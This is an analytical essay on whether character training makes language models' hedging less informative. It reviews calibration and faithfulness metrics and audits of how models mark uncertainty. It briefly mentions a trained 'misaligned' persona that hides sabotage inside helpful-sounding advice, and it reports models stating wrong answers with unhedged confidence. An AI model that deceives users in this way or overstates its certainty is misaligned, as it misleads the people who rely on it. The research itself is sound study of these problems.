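# Whether a fixed character voice flattens the expression of uncertainty in model outputs

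## What a character voice is and how models express uncertainty

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Companies train these models further to hold conversations and answer questions. Part of that training gives an assistant a character voice, meaning a stable tone, manner and self-presentation that it keeps across topics and users. An assistant's factual claims vary a great deal in how likely they are to be true. People usually mark such differences with phrases like "probably" or "I'm not sure". A stable voice could interfere with this, making well-founded and shaky claims sound alike.

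Suppose someone asks an assistant how the stones got to Stonehenge, and it gives this friendly answer:

> Oh, this is a good one! Most of the smaller stones came from the Preseli Hills in west Wales. People dragged them overland to Salisbury Plain. They wanted a monument that would unite the peoples of ancient Britain.

The same assistant could also have written this:

> Oh, this is a good one! Most of the smaller stones came from the Preseli Hills in west Wales, and geologists have matched the rock. People probably dragged them overland to Salisbury Plain. It's much harder to say why they bothered. Maybe they wanted a monument to unite the peoples of ancient Britain, but that's a guess.

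The evidence for the Welsh origin is strong. Transport by land is the favoured explanation, though some researchers have argued for boats or glaciers. The motive is conjecture. Someone who reads only the first answer can't learn any of this, while the second answer makes it clear and is just as friendly. A character voice therefore doesn't require equal certainty throughout. Whether training a model to hold one voice makes its answers more like the first is an empirical question.

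A character voice could damage the expression of uncertainty in two ways. It might cause a level shift, making every claim sound more certain, or less certain, while keeping the claims in the same order of certainty. A reader who knows the assistant well can correct for this, as they would for a friend who exaggerates. Or it might cause flattening, shrinking the differences between claims until likely and unlikely ones sound equally certain. Readers can't correct for flattening, because the wording no longer shows which claims are more likely.

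### How an assistant gets its voice

A model trained only to predict text has no voice of its own and can continue a sermon or a forum quarrel equally well. Post-training, which covers everything developers do to the model after that stage, narrows the range to something like a helpful assistant. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this assistant persona as under-specified, and uses the term "character training" for the fine-tuning that fills in its traits and manner of speaking. Developers want a pleasant tone, but they also hope that traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness will help an assistant cope with unfamiliar situations and with users whose values differ.

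A developer can put a voice into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or into a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Claude's character is largely in the weights. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude’s new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its system prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirmed that the document was part of training. Anthropic uses the published version to generate synthetic training data and rank candidate responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

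OpenAI has also used the lighter method, prompting. Its *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 record a system prompt change that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context. ChatGPT users could already choose another base style and adjust qualities such as warmth and emoji use. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the effect of a prompted persona on expressed uncertainty is at best a hint about the effect of a trained one.

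A character voice can be steady within one model and still change at the next release. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. The study draws on 300,000 conversations and places the values that Claude expresses on four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour.

### The Open Character Training method

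Companies do not fully disclose how they train a model's character. In November 2025, Maiya and colleagues published the first open implementation of character training, with code, data and trained models, so outsiders can see each step where a voice might affect hedging.

The method begins with a constitution, here a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes statements about finding room for levity in serious topics and joking about its own imperfections. The researchers wrote constitutions for 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing (candid, and concerned above all with the good of humanity), loving, and misaligned (a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice). They trained each persona into three fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5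 7B and Gemma 3 4B, always starting from a version that already behaved as an assistant.

The next step is distillation, the transfer of behaviour from one model to another. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without the constitution. An algorithm called direct preference optimization then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable relative to the student's original ones. Some of the prompts come from a general dataset, and the rest come from a new collection related to the individual statements in the constitution.

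In the last stage, introspection, the student writes its own training material. It responds a thousand times to each of ten prompts for reflection on its character, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also produces 2,000 ten-turn conversations, playing both sides. Further training on these 12,000 transcripts fills in details that the constitution left out. For instance, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

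Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character had changed by having the models act out traits, rather than asking them to describe themselves. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without announcing its choice. Another model then judged from the answer which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such trials, they ranked the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models from three different companies had come to have much the same personality. The trained characters also withstood attempts to break them better than characters created by a system prompt, and scores on common tests of ability barely changed.

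Maiya and colleagues describe the effect as a change in manner more than content. Their example is a question about where to buy steroids. Every version of Llama declined to help, the caring one with a gentle suggestion and the sarcastic one with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Manner and content are easy enough to separate in a refusal but much harder to separate in a factual claim, because a word like "probably" affects both how a speaker sounds and what the speaker has asserted. Common tests of ability mostly score whether an answer is right, so a model could keep the same score while its hedging changed completely.

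There is some reason to expect such a change, because distillation compares whole answers and does not separate tone from caution. If the teacher, playing a nonchalant assistant, leaves out caveats that the student would have included, the student learns to omit them as it learns the tone. Even where the teacher's hedging varies, it is not a guide to what the student knows, because the teacher is a different model that has learned different things. A student that imitates the teacher's confident answers may learn to sound confident without learning the facts that support them.

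Several of the personas also have a built-in degree of certainty. The remorseful assistant downplays its skills and keeps asking for reassurance, and the impulsive one jumps to conclusions. These are general dispositions that don't depend on the strength of the evidence for a particular claim. Such a trait might produce only a level shift, and experiments on trained personas are needed to find out whether it does more.

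### Hedging in human speech

Linguists have studied for decades how people convey certainty, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) applies much of that work to language models. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is, such as the verbs "think" and "believe", the modal verbs "might" and "must", and the adverbs "probably" and "certainly". Markers that lower the certainty of a statement are called hedges, and those that raise it are called strengtheners. Speakers can also use numbers, as in "there is a 40% chance that Mo will pass the exam".

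Hedging is part of competent speech. Ulmer and colleagues adopt the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A speaker who is unsure and gives no sign of it falls short of that standard. Ulmer and colleagues also review experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once listeners found out that they had been wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better.

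People hedge for reasons other than doubt. They hedge to be polite, and they do it more when the consequences are serious, when they don't want to be held to a claim, and when they are talking to a manager, teacher or parent rather than an equal. Someone who tells the boss "you might have misread this figure" may be certain that the boss misread it. Strengtheners don't always show confidence either, since a speaker may say "I'm sure" just to persuade.

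A character voice can flatten uncertainty by removing hedges. An assistant with a warm or deferential character could do as much harm by adding them everywhere out of courtesy, because readers who see "I think" before every statement soon learn to ignore it.

Uncertainty markers are imprecise even when speakers use them honestly. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. Interpretation also depends on context. Listeners took the word to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Numbers are more precise, but people tend to treat a round figure such as 60% as an approximation. Choosing between the two is awkward for assistant designers because speakers tend to prefer giving their uncertainty in words,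 while listeners tend to prefer getting it in numbers.

Ulmer and colleagues say that hedging depends on a speaker's habits, as well as on what the speaker knows and whom they are addressing. Some of a person's hedging is therefore part of their voice, while the rest varies with the subject. People combine the two easily. A doctor with a dry manner is just as dry when saying "it's a sprain" as when saying "it could be a fracture, so let's get an X-ray". So human speech gives no reason to think that a recognisable style prevents someone from expressing degrees of certainty, though a given training method may not preserve both.

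### Samples, wording and what the reader hears

"The model is confident" can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings when arguing about overconfident assistants. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, offer a useful way to distinguish them. One of their examples is a short answer about Barack Obama that states without hedging that he is an American politician, but hedges the claim about his birth year: "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."

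A language model produces text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Yona and colleagues use this variation to estimate intrinsic confidence, the model's own certainty in a claim. They collect 20 more answers to the question and count how many contradict the original. If the original answer gives 1961 as a year of birth and five of the 20 give another year, the model's confidence in 1961 is 0.75. A user who sees only one answer can't make this estimate, because it depends on how the answers vary.

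The wording of that single answer need not match how consistent the model's answers are. A model might give the same year 20 times out of 20 and still write "I think", or it might give six different years and state each without hedging.

The confidence a reader infers from the wording is a separate measure. Yona and colleagues call it decisiveness and define it as the probability that someone would assign to a claim judging only from the response. The wording alone does not determine this probability, since "possible" can suggest 20% to one person and 80% to another.

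None of these is the same as being correct. A model can give the same wrong year on every try. If it then states that year without hedging, its wording is faithful to its intrinsic confidence but badly calibrated, because calibration means agreement between expressed confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. A remedy that only matches the wording to the sampled answers would not fix such errors.

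A character voice could interfere at any of these points. It is most likely to affect the wording, since character training works on that most directly. But training also changes the model's weights, which may alter which answers it gives and how consistently it gives them. Tone may also affect readers, who may give more weight to a "probably" from a brisk, expert-sounding assistant than from a timid one. A study that examines only the wording will miss both effects.

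### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, asks for both a steady character and calibrated language. It makes honesty a core aspect of that character and lists calibration as a component of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which rules out needless hedging as well as overclaiming. It also rejects "hedge-everything" helpfulness and says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone is epistemic cowardice, which violates honesty.

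The authors want Claude's core identity and principles to stay steady even when its tone changes. A company that builds a product on Claude may give it another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", but may not instruct it to abandon that identity or those principles while it plays the part. This implies that a breezy shopping assistant built on Claude should be as calibrated about a product's battery life as Claude would be under its own name.

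Askell and colleagues put honesty ahead of tone, saying Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In their example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have been done. Claude may point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time, instead of falsely assuring them that nothing could have been done. Claude may adjust emphasis and framing to suit the tone, as long as the answer stays honest. This rule is sensible, but it does not cover the Stonehenge answer. The worked cases on honesty mostly concern what to mention or whose views Claude is voicing. None shows how one voice should convey the difference between strong and weak claims in an ordinary factual answer.

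Askell and colleagues also report that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. They worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalise into a trait of caring more about covering itself than about the person. A rule about caveats could presumably generalise in the same way, so that Claude adds them out of habit rather than in response to particular doubts. Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself rather than Anthropic in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argues that writing a constitution at least forces a developer to look at a model's whole character at once, including the tensions between its commitments.

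OpenAI's guidance has moved away from prescribing a voice. Its public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default conversational style in early 2025 as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", with room for adaptation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announced a version reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The same revision removed most of the detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports the changelog's explanation that style should now follow users' preferences more closely.

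On paper, this separates uncertainty, which falls under honesty, from voice, which is largely up to the user. But people disagree about where to draw the line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the sections OpenAI cut as style guidance included "be curious" and "love humanity", which he thinks are not stylistic preferences at all. He also sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A voice chosen by the user is also still a single voice, so someone who sets ChatGPT to a warmer style gets that style for every claim in every answer.

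The early 2025 version of the Spec shows how the two demands might conflict. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the principle "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, one level below the ban on lying. Guidelines in the Spec are weak defaults that context can implicitly override, so a developer who asked for a bold, punchy brand voice might have removed some of the hedging without mentioning it.

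The October 2025 version contained a good example of graded language. OpenAI (2025) imagined a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that dizziness has many possible causes, names the typical one in such cases, and says when to see a doctor. The disapproved answer is a bare diagnosis. OpenAI filed the example under regulated advice, though, so it officially illustrates medical caution rather than matching words to confidence. A rule for synthetic speech in the same version is more relevant. The assistant had to keep the preset voice that the user or developer had selected, but it could vary tone, pace and vocabulary as far as a human speaker could with one voice. The same rule would work quite well for hedging in text.

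All of this is evidence of what developers intend. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI has begun to measure the gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow the Spec. The Spec covers much besides uncertainty, including conflicting instructions and formatting, so a model could do well on these tests overall even if its hedges carried very little information.

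## How to measure whether expressed uncertainty has been flattened

To test whether a character voice has made an assistant's hedges less informative, researchers have to compare how sure it sounds of different claims, because an average can hide those differences. Suppose an assistant used to sound 90% sure of its well-supported claims and 50% sure of its shaky ones. A bolder voice might raise those figures to 95% and 55%, which is a level shift, or make every claim sound 75% sure, which is flattening. If the assistant makes equal numbers of both kinds of claim, its average certainty rises from 70% to 75% in either case.

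### Reasons to expect a level shift, flattening or neither

A level shift is the easiest effect to predict, since a bold assistant will probably sound surer about everything. Commercial pressure may also favour boldness. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) discuss the argument that users prefer decisive answers, and that this is partly why assistants trained on human preferences sound decisive. They reply that an assistant can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without making the whole answer tentative.

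A level shift becomes flattening when some claims are already near the end of the scale and can't move much further. In ordinary prose, a push towards confidence barely changes an unhedged claim, which already sounds close to certain, but it removes the "probably" from a shakier one, so the two then read alike. Numerical confidence has a ceiling as well. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average the models gave 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50. Cacioli points out that no later rescaling can recover an ordering that the models never expressed. These models had no special persona, so the result illustrates the ceiling but doesn't show whether a character would push a model into it.

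Flattening could also come directly from the training signal. Developers often refine a voice by having people or models compare candidate answers. A rater judging whether an answer sounds like the character will notice its tone before a weak claim, and may have no time to check the claims. Training on such judgments would reward hedging every sentence as much as suits the character, regardless of the evidence.

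But a character can include being open about doubt, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude intends. Such a character might even help preserve different degrees of hedging, since raters would have a reason to mark down answers that express more confidence than the model has.

Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model may learn to imitate honest uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its hedges would then vary from claim to claim without reflecting how reliable each claim is. A useful measure therefore has to compare the wording of a claim with whether the claim is true, or with the model's confidence in it, because counting hedges or checking that they vary would miss this problem.

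### Comparing confidence with the truth

Suppose an assistant makes 20 factual claims. Ten are well supported, and nine of those are correct. The other ten are weakly supported, and five of those are correct, so 14 of the 20 claims (70%) are correct overall. We assume for now that the wording of each claim corresponds to a specific confidence level between 0 and 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. To compute it, a researcher sorts the claims into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are correct:

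> ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

The sum runs over the bins. In each bin, n is the number of claims, a is the share that are correct, and c is the average confidence. N is the total number of claims, and a perfect score is 0.

The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p in a claim and the outcome z, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not:

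> Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − z)²

Lower is better. Meteorologists split this score into three parts, and Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply the same split to language models:

> Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n/N) × (c − a)². It is a squared form of calibration error, so a low value is good, despite the name.
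- Resolution is Σ (n/N) × (a − m)², where m is the share of all claims that are correct. It is high when claims voiced with different confidence also differ a lot in accuracy.
- Uncertainty is m(1 − m). It depends only on how often the assistant is right, and the voice cannot change it unless it changes the answers.

The split is exact when all the claims in a bin have the same confidence.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. Across all pairings of a correct claim with an incorrect one, it is the share in which the correct claim has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

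The assistant could voice its 20 claims in many ways. The table gives six, with the confidence it expresses in each group of claims.

| Voice | Well-supported claims | Shaky claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Flat at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Flat at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Graded, shifted up by 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
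| Graded, shifted down by 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Compressed | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

ECE can hide complete flattening. The graded voice and the voice that is flat at 0.7 both have a perfect ECE, although a reader of the flat one learns nothing about which claims to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always gives an ECE of zero. ECE can even favour flattening, since the voice that is graded but shifted up by 0.1 scores worse than the flat voice.

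The Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.21 when the voice goes flat, and the extra 0.04 is exactly the resolution lost. But a timid voice that lowers every stated probability by 0.2 also scores 0.21. It keeps all its resolution, and its extra 0.04 is reliability error, which a reader could correct. Distinguishing the two voices therefore requires splitting the score into reliability and resolution.

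AUROC is unaffected by level shifts, so it is well suited to detecting flattening. For the graded voice there are 14 × 6 = 84 pairs. The correct claim sounds surer in 45 of them and ties in 34, which gives (45 + 17)/84, or about 0.74. Even this voice scores well below 1, because it expresses the same confidence in the five correct shaky claims as in the five incorrect ones. It is therefore sensible to compare a voice's score with that of the same assistant before it acquired the voice.

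The compressed voice shrinks the gap in expressed confidence between the two groups from 0.40 to 0.10, but it keeps the claims in order, so AUROC doesn't change. Resolution doesn't change either if the bins are a tenth wide. With five bins instead of ten, 0.65 and 0.75 fall into the same bin, and both ECE and resolution drop to 0. Few readers could detect a gap of 0.10 in ordinary prose, given how loosely people interpret words like "possible". A study of flattening should therefore also report the difference in expressed confidence between claims that are likely and claims that are not.

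These weaknesses matter with real models too. Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of estimating confidence on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. After calibration, the models' stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because it clustered near the overall success rate. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a Llama model. The ECE of the model's stated confidence was 0.170, close to the 0.161 for the probability it assigned to its own answer being true. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510, against 0.673 for the assigned probability, so it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones little better than chance.

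AUROC can also overstate how well a model expresses uncertainty. In Cacioli's experiment it ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 even though confidence was at the ceiling for most answers, because the few exceptions were enough to lift it above chance. Even a respectable AUROC may be of limited use. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. They recommend plotting this trade-off in full instead of relying on a single number.

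### Comparing wording with the model's own confidence

All of these measures need an answer key, and they hold a model responsible for errors it may have no way of detecting. Yona and colleagues argue that if a model can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones, a demand for calibration amounts to a demand that it hedge everything equally, which makes hedging useless. Their alternative is to compare the decisiveness of each claim with the model's intrinsic confidence in it. The faithfulness of an answer is

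> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

where the average is over the claims in the answer. A score of 1 means that every claim sounds exactly as certain as the model is.

Averaging this over many answers would favour confident models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness is simply its average confidence, so a model with confidence near 1 would do well without adjusting its wording to anything. Yona and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then gives each bin equal weight:

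> cMFG = average over v of (mean faithfulness of answers with intrinsic confidence v)

Here v is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the score is calculated as if every model were sure, unsure and in between equally often.

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline because a model scores 0.5 if it is always decisive or if its decisiveness is random. Later papers make broader claims. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) says a model scores 0.5 when its decisiveness is "completely unrelated" to its confidence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the worst case of uncorrelated wording. If these broader claims are right, any score well above 0.5 shows that the wording reflects the model's confidence at least a little.

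The formula doesn't support that conclusion. None of these papers gives the score of a constant voice in general, but it takes only a line of algebra. Suppose each answer contains one claim, always with the same decisiveness d. The average distance between d and a confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, so

> cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2 = 0.75 − (d − 0.5)²

A voice that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.5, as Yona and colleagues say. A constant decisiveness of 0.7 scores 0.71, and a constant 0.5 scores 0.75. Random wording scores about 0.67 if its decisiveness is drawn evenly from the whole range, and 0.5 only if it is a coin flip between total certainty and total doubt. Wording unrelated to the model's confidence can therefore score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75.

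Yona, Geva and Matias report typical cMFG scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. An assistant that attached "it's about fifty-fifty" to every claim would score higher than nearly all of them without telling the reader which claims are more reliable. If a gentler character raised an assistant's cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7, the cause might be better-placed hedges or just a softer tone throughout.

The measure can also give a low score to a voice that preserves how the model's claims rank by confidence. For example, suppose a voice adds 0.3 to the model's confidence in every claim, up to a maximum of 1. Its wording still distinguishes all claims below 0.7, and a regular reader could learn to discount it. But its cMFG is 0.745, slightly lower than that of the assistant that calls everything fifty-fifty. A fair test would therefore report the score of the best constant voice on the same answers and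 count only a model's improvement over that score.

A refined version of the measure, cMFG*, corrects for models that never have low intrinsic confidence and so leave the lower bins empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1. If researchers fill the six empty bins with 0.5, that model scores only 0.7. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this by putting equal numbers of answers in each bin, weighting the bins by width, and covering only the model's own range of confidence.

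This is fairer to the faithful model, but it raises the score for constant wording even further. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a voice fixed at 0.8 scores 0.9, and one that never hedges scores 0.8. The baseline of 0.5 no longer applies, and each model needs its own.

Rank correlation avoids the constant-voice problem. It asks whether the claims that sound surest are also the ones in which the model has most confidence. A researcher ranks the claims once by decisiveness and once by intrinsic confidence. If there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

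> ρ = 1 − 6 Σ k² / (N(N² − 1))

where k is the difference between a claim's two ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, and a level shift leaves it alone unless claims hit the ceiling. For a completely flat voice it has no value, because there is nothing to rank, so researchers who drop undefined results would be dropping the clearest cases of flattening. Like AUROC, it does not register compression.

A measure of flattening also has to compare individual claims. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets. An assistant could do well on that test by sounding equally cautious about every claim in a hard dataset and equally sure about every claim in an easy one.

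### How researchers obtain the scores

Decisiveness scores usually come from another language model acting as a judge, which picks out the claims in an answer and rates how certain each sounds, following worked examples. To check such a judge, Yona and colleagues inserted standard hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and found good overall agreement between its ratings and a survey of how people interpret those phrases. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 answers and found that the original set-up correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, while their own judge and instructions reached 0.67. With a newer judge, Gani and colleagues got 0.88 on short answers but only 0.63 on longer texts, which are closer to what a conversational assistant writes.

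In a study of character voices, the main worry is that tone will affect the judge's scores. Gani and colleagues tell their judge to rate assertiveness, meaning how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments. One of their worked examples is an angry rant about climate policy, partly in capitals, which scores 0.779. "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" scores 0.689. A judge trained on such examples might rate a lively character as assertive throughout, even if its hedges were well placed. Researchers could test for this by writing the same claims with the same hedges in several voices and checking whether the scores change.

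Answers that admit ignorance are also hard to score. Gani and colleagues' instructions assign maximum decisiveness to an answer that declines the question, while Yona and colleagues exclude such answers. In their experiments, models declined about 1% of questions by default and about 10% when told to express uncertainty. Excluding these answers could hide part of the benefit of a candid character, because "I don't know" is often its most useful answer.

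A model's stated confidence depends on how researchers ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass when a wrong answer would lose points. The rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When models had claimed at least 90% confidence, they still passed 26.8% of the time. A persona might therefore flatten uncertainty in only the numbers or only the prose.

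Researchers usually estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by resampling, or asking it the same question repeatedly, and the result depends on how they compare the answers. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions as disagreement, so "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" both support the same claim about a birthplace. For longer answers, Liu and colleagues have a judge check each claim against each of 20 new answers, scoring the claim 1 if the new answer supports it, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. A correct but incidental detail may look doubtful under this method because the other answers leave it out.

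Other estimates of the model's confidence use the probabilities it assigns to its words, or its internal activity, and can lead to different conclusions about the same text. Gani and colleagues found that decisiveness correlated with confidence at 0.63 when they used word probabilities and at 0.10 when they used resampling. More than one estimate should support a claim that a voice has become less faithful.

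The most serious limitation of resampling is that the samples can agree on a wrong answer, in which case stating that answer without hedging counts as faithful. Character training could accidentally cause this by making a model give the same answer to a question every time, right or wrong. The model would then score perfectly on faithfulness without ever hedging. A study therefore also has to check whether the answers are correct, and measure the model's confidence before and after it acquires the voice.

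## Audits of how finished assistants mark uncertainty

By default, many assistants hardly mark uncertainty. The broadest evidence comes from the *MetaFaith* benchmark, in which Liu and colleagues asked 16 models 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including obscure trivia, school science, maths problems and unanswerable questions. They asked every question with a prompt that did not mention uncertainty, and again with each of four short instructions to express it. They then compared each answer's decisiveness with the model's intrinsic confidence.

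Under the plain prompt, average decisiveness was close to 1.0 even when a model was very unsure. Average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and a model that never hedges would score 0.5. The two commercial models came very close to 0.5 on PopQA and SimpleQA, two datasets of short factual questions. GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.50 and 0.51 respectively, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.51 on both.

Some of the lower averages are harder to interpret because both commercial models scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations. Taken literally, this score means they sounded certain of claims their repeated answers never supported, or doubtful of claims they always repeated. Neither seems likely across a whole dataset, so the score may have more to do with how the benchmark handles an unusual task than with the models. Without HaluEval, GPT-4o-Mini's average rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

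GPT-4o-Mini sometimes gave readers no sign that it was unsure, even when the prompt told it to express uncertainty. Asked who wrote the novel *The Wars*, it correctly replied "Timothy Findley," the same name it gave every time. Asked who produced the film *Yuva*, it wrongly replied "A.R. Rahman," with no more hedging. Its confidence in that answer was only 0.40, because its other attempts named several different people. The same instruction did sometimes work. For the screenwriter of *Partner*, where confidence was 0.10, the model wrote "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar."

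With the best simple instruction for each dataset, the models' average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, but a softer tone throughout could produce that improvement on its own. Liu and colleagues also correlated average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets. For 13 of the 14 post-trained models, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test is coarse, but it gives no sign that the models hedged more on the datasets where they were less confident.

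The format of the test probably explains some of the flatness. Many of the questions call for only a name or number, and one maths prompt asked for only the final answer. A person at a pub quiz would also answer "Timothy Findley" without saying how sure they were. The same assistants might hedge more when explaining something at length.

More recent models hedge wrong answers a little more often than right ones, but not enough to help a reader much. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights and asked only for accurate, concise answers. Two people, rather than a judge model, coded the hedging. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging carried some information. But the wording separated right answers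 from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For example, they asked which tribe "this chief" led instead of naming Geronimo. The models requested clarification or declined in about a third of these cases, which is a good way to express uncertainty. In the rest they guessed what the question meant, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The models could evidently detect that a question was incomplete, but only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

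The coding scheme may have hidden some distinctions. The middle of its three levels combined answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements, so some answers that counted as unhedged had a mild hedge. The raters also agreed only moderately at first, and had to reread the definitions and score the answers again. A finer scale might have given an AUROC somewhat above 0.56, though it could not have helped with errors that the models stated flatly.

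### Whether hedges have consistent meanings

The way people usually understand a hedge may not be the right standard for what an assistant means by it. A terse character might say "I suppose" only when it is nearly certain, and a regular user would soon learn this. *MetaFaith* would give such an assistant a lower score, because its judge scores phrases by how people usually understand them.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan test whether models at least follow rules of their own. They define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of an epistemic marker as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

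> MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

Here E is the marker, S is the number of sentences in which the model uses it on a given dataset, and the sum runs over those sentences. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the MIC of "probably" is 0.7. Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a hedge as a marker too. They calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain.

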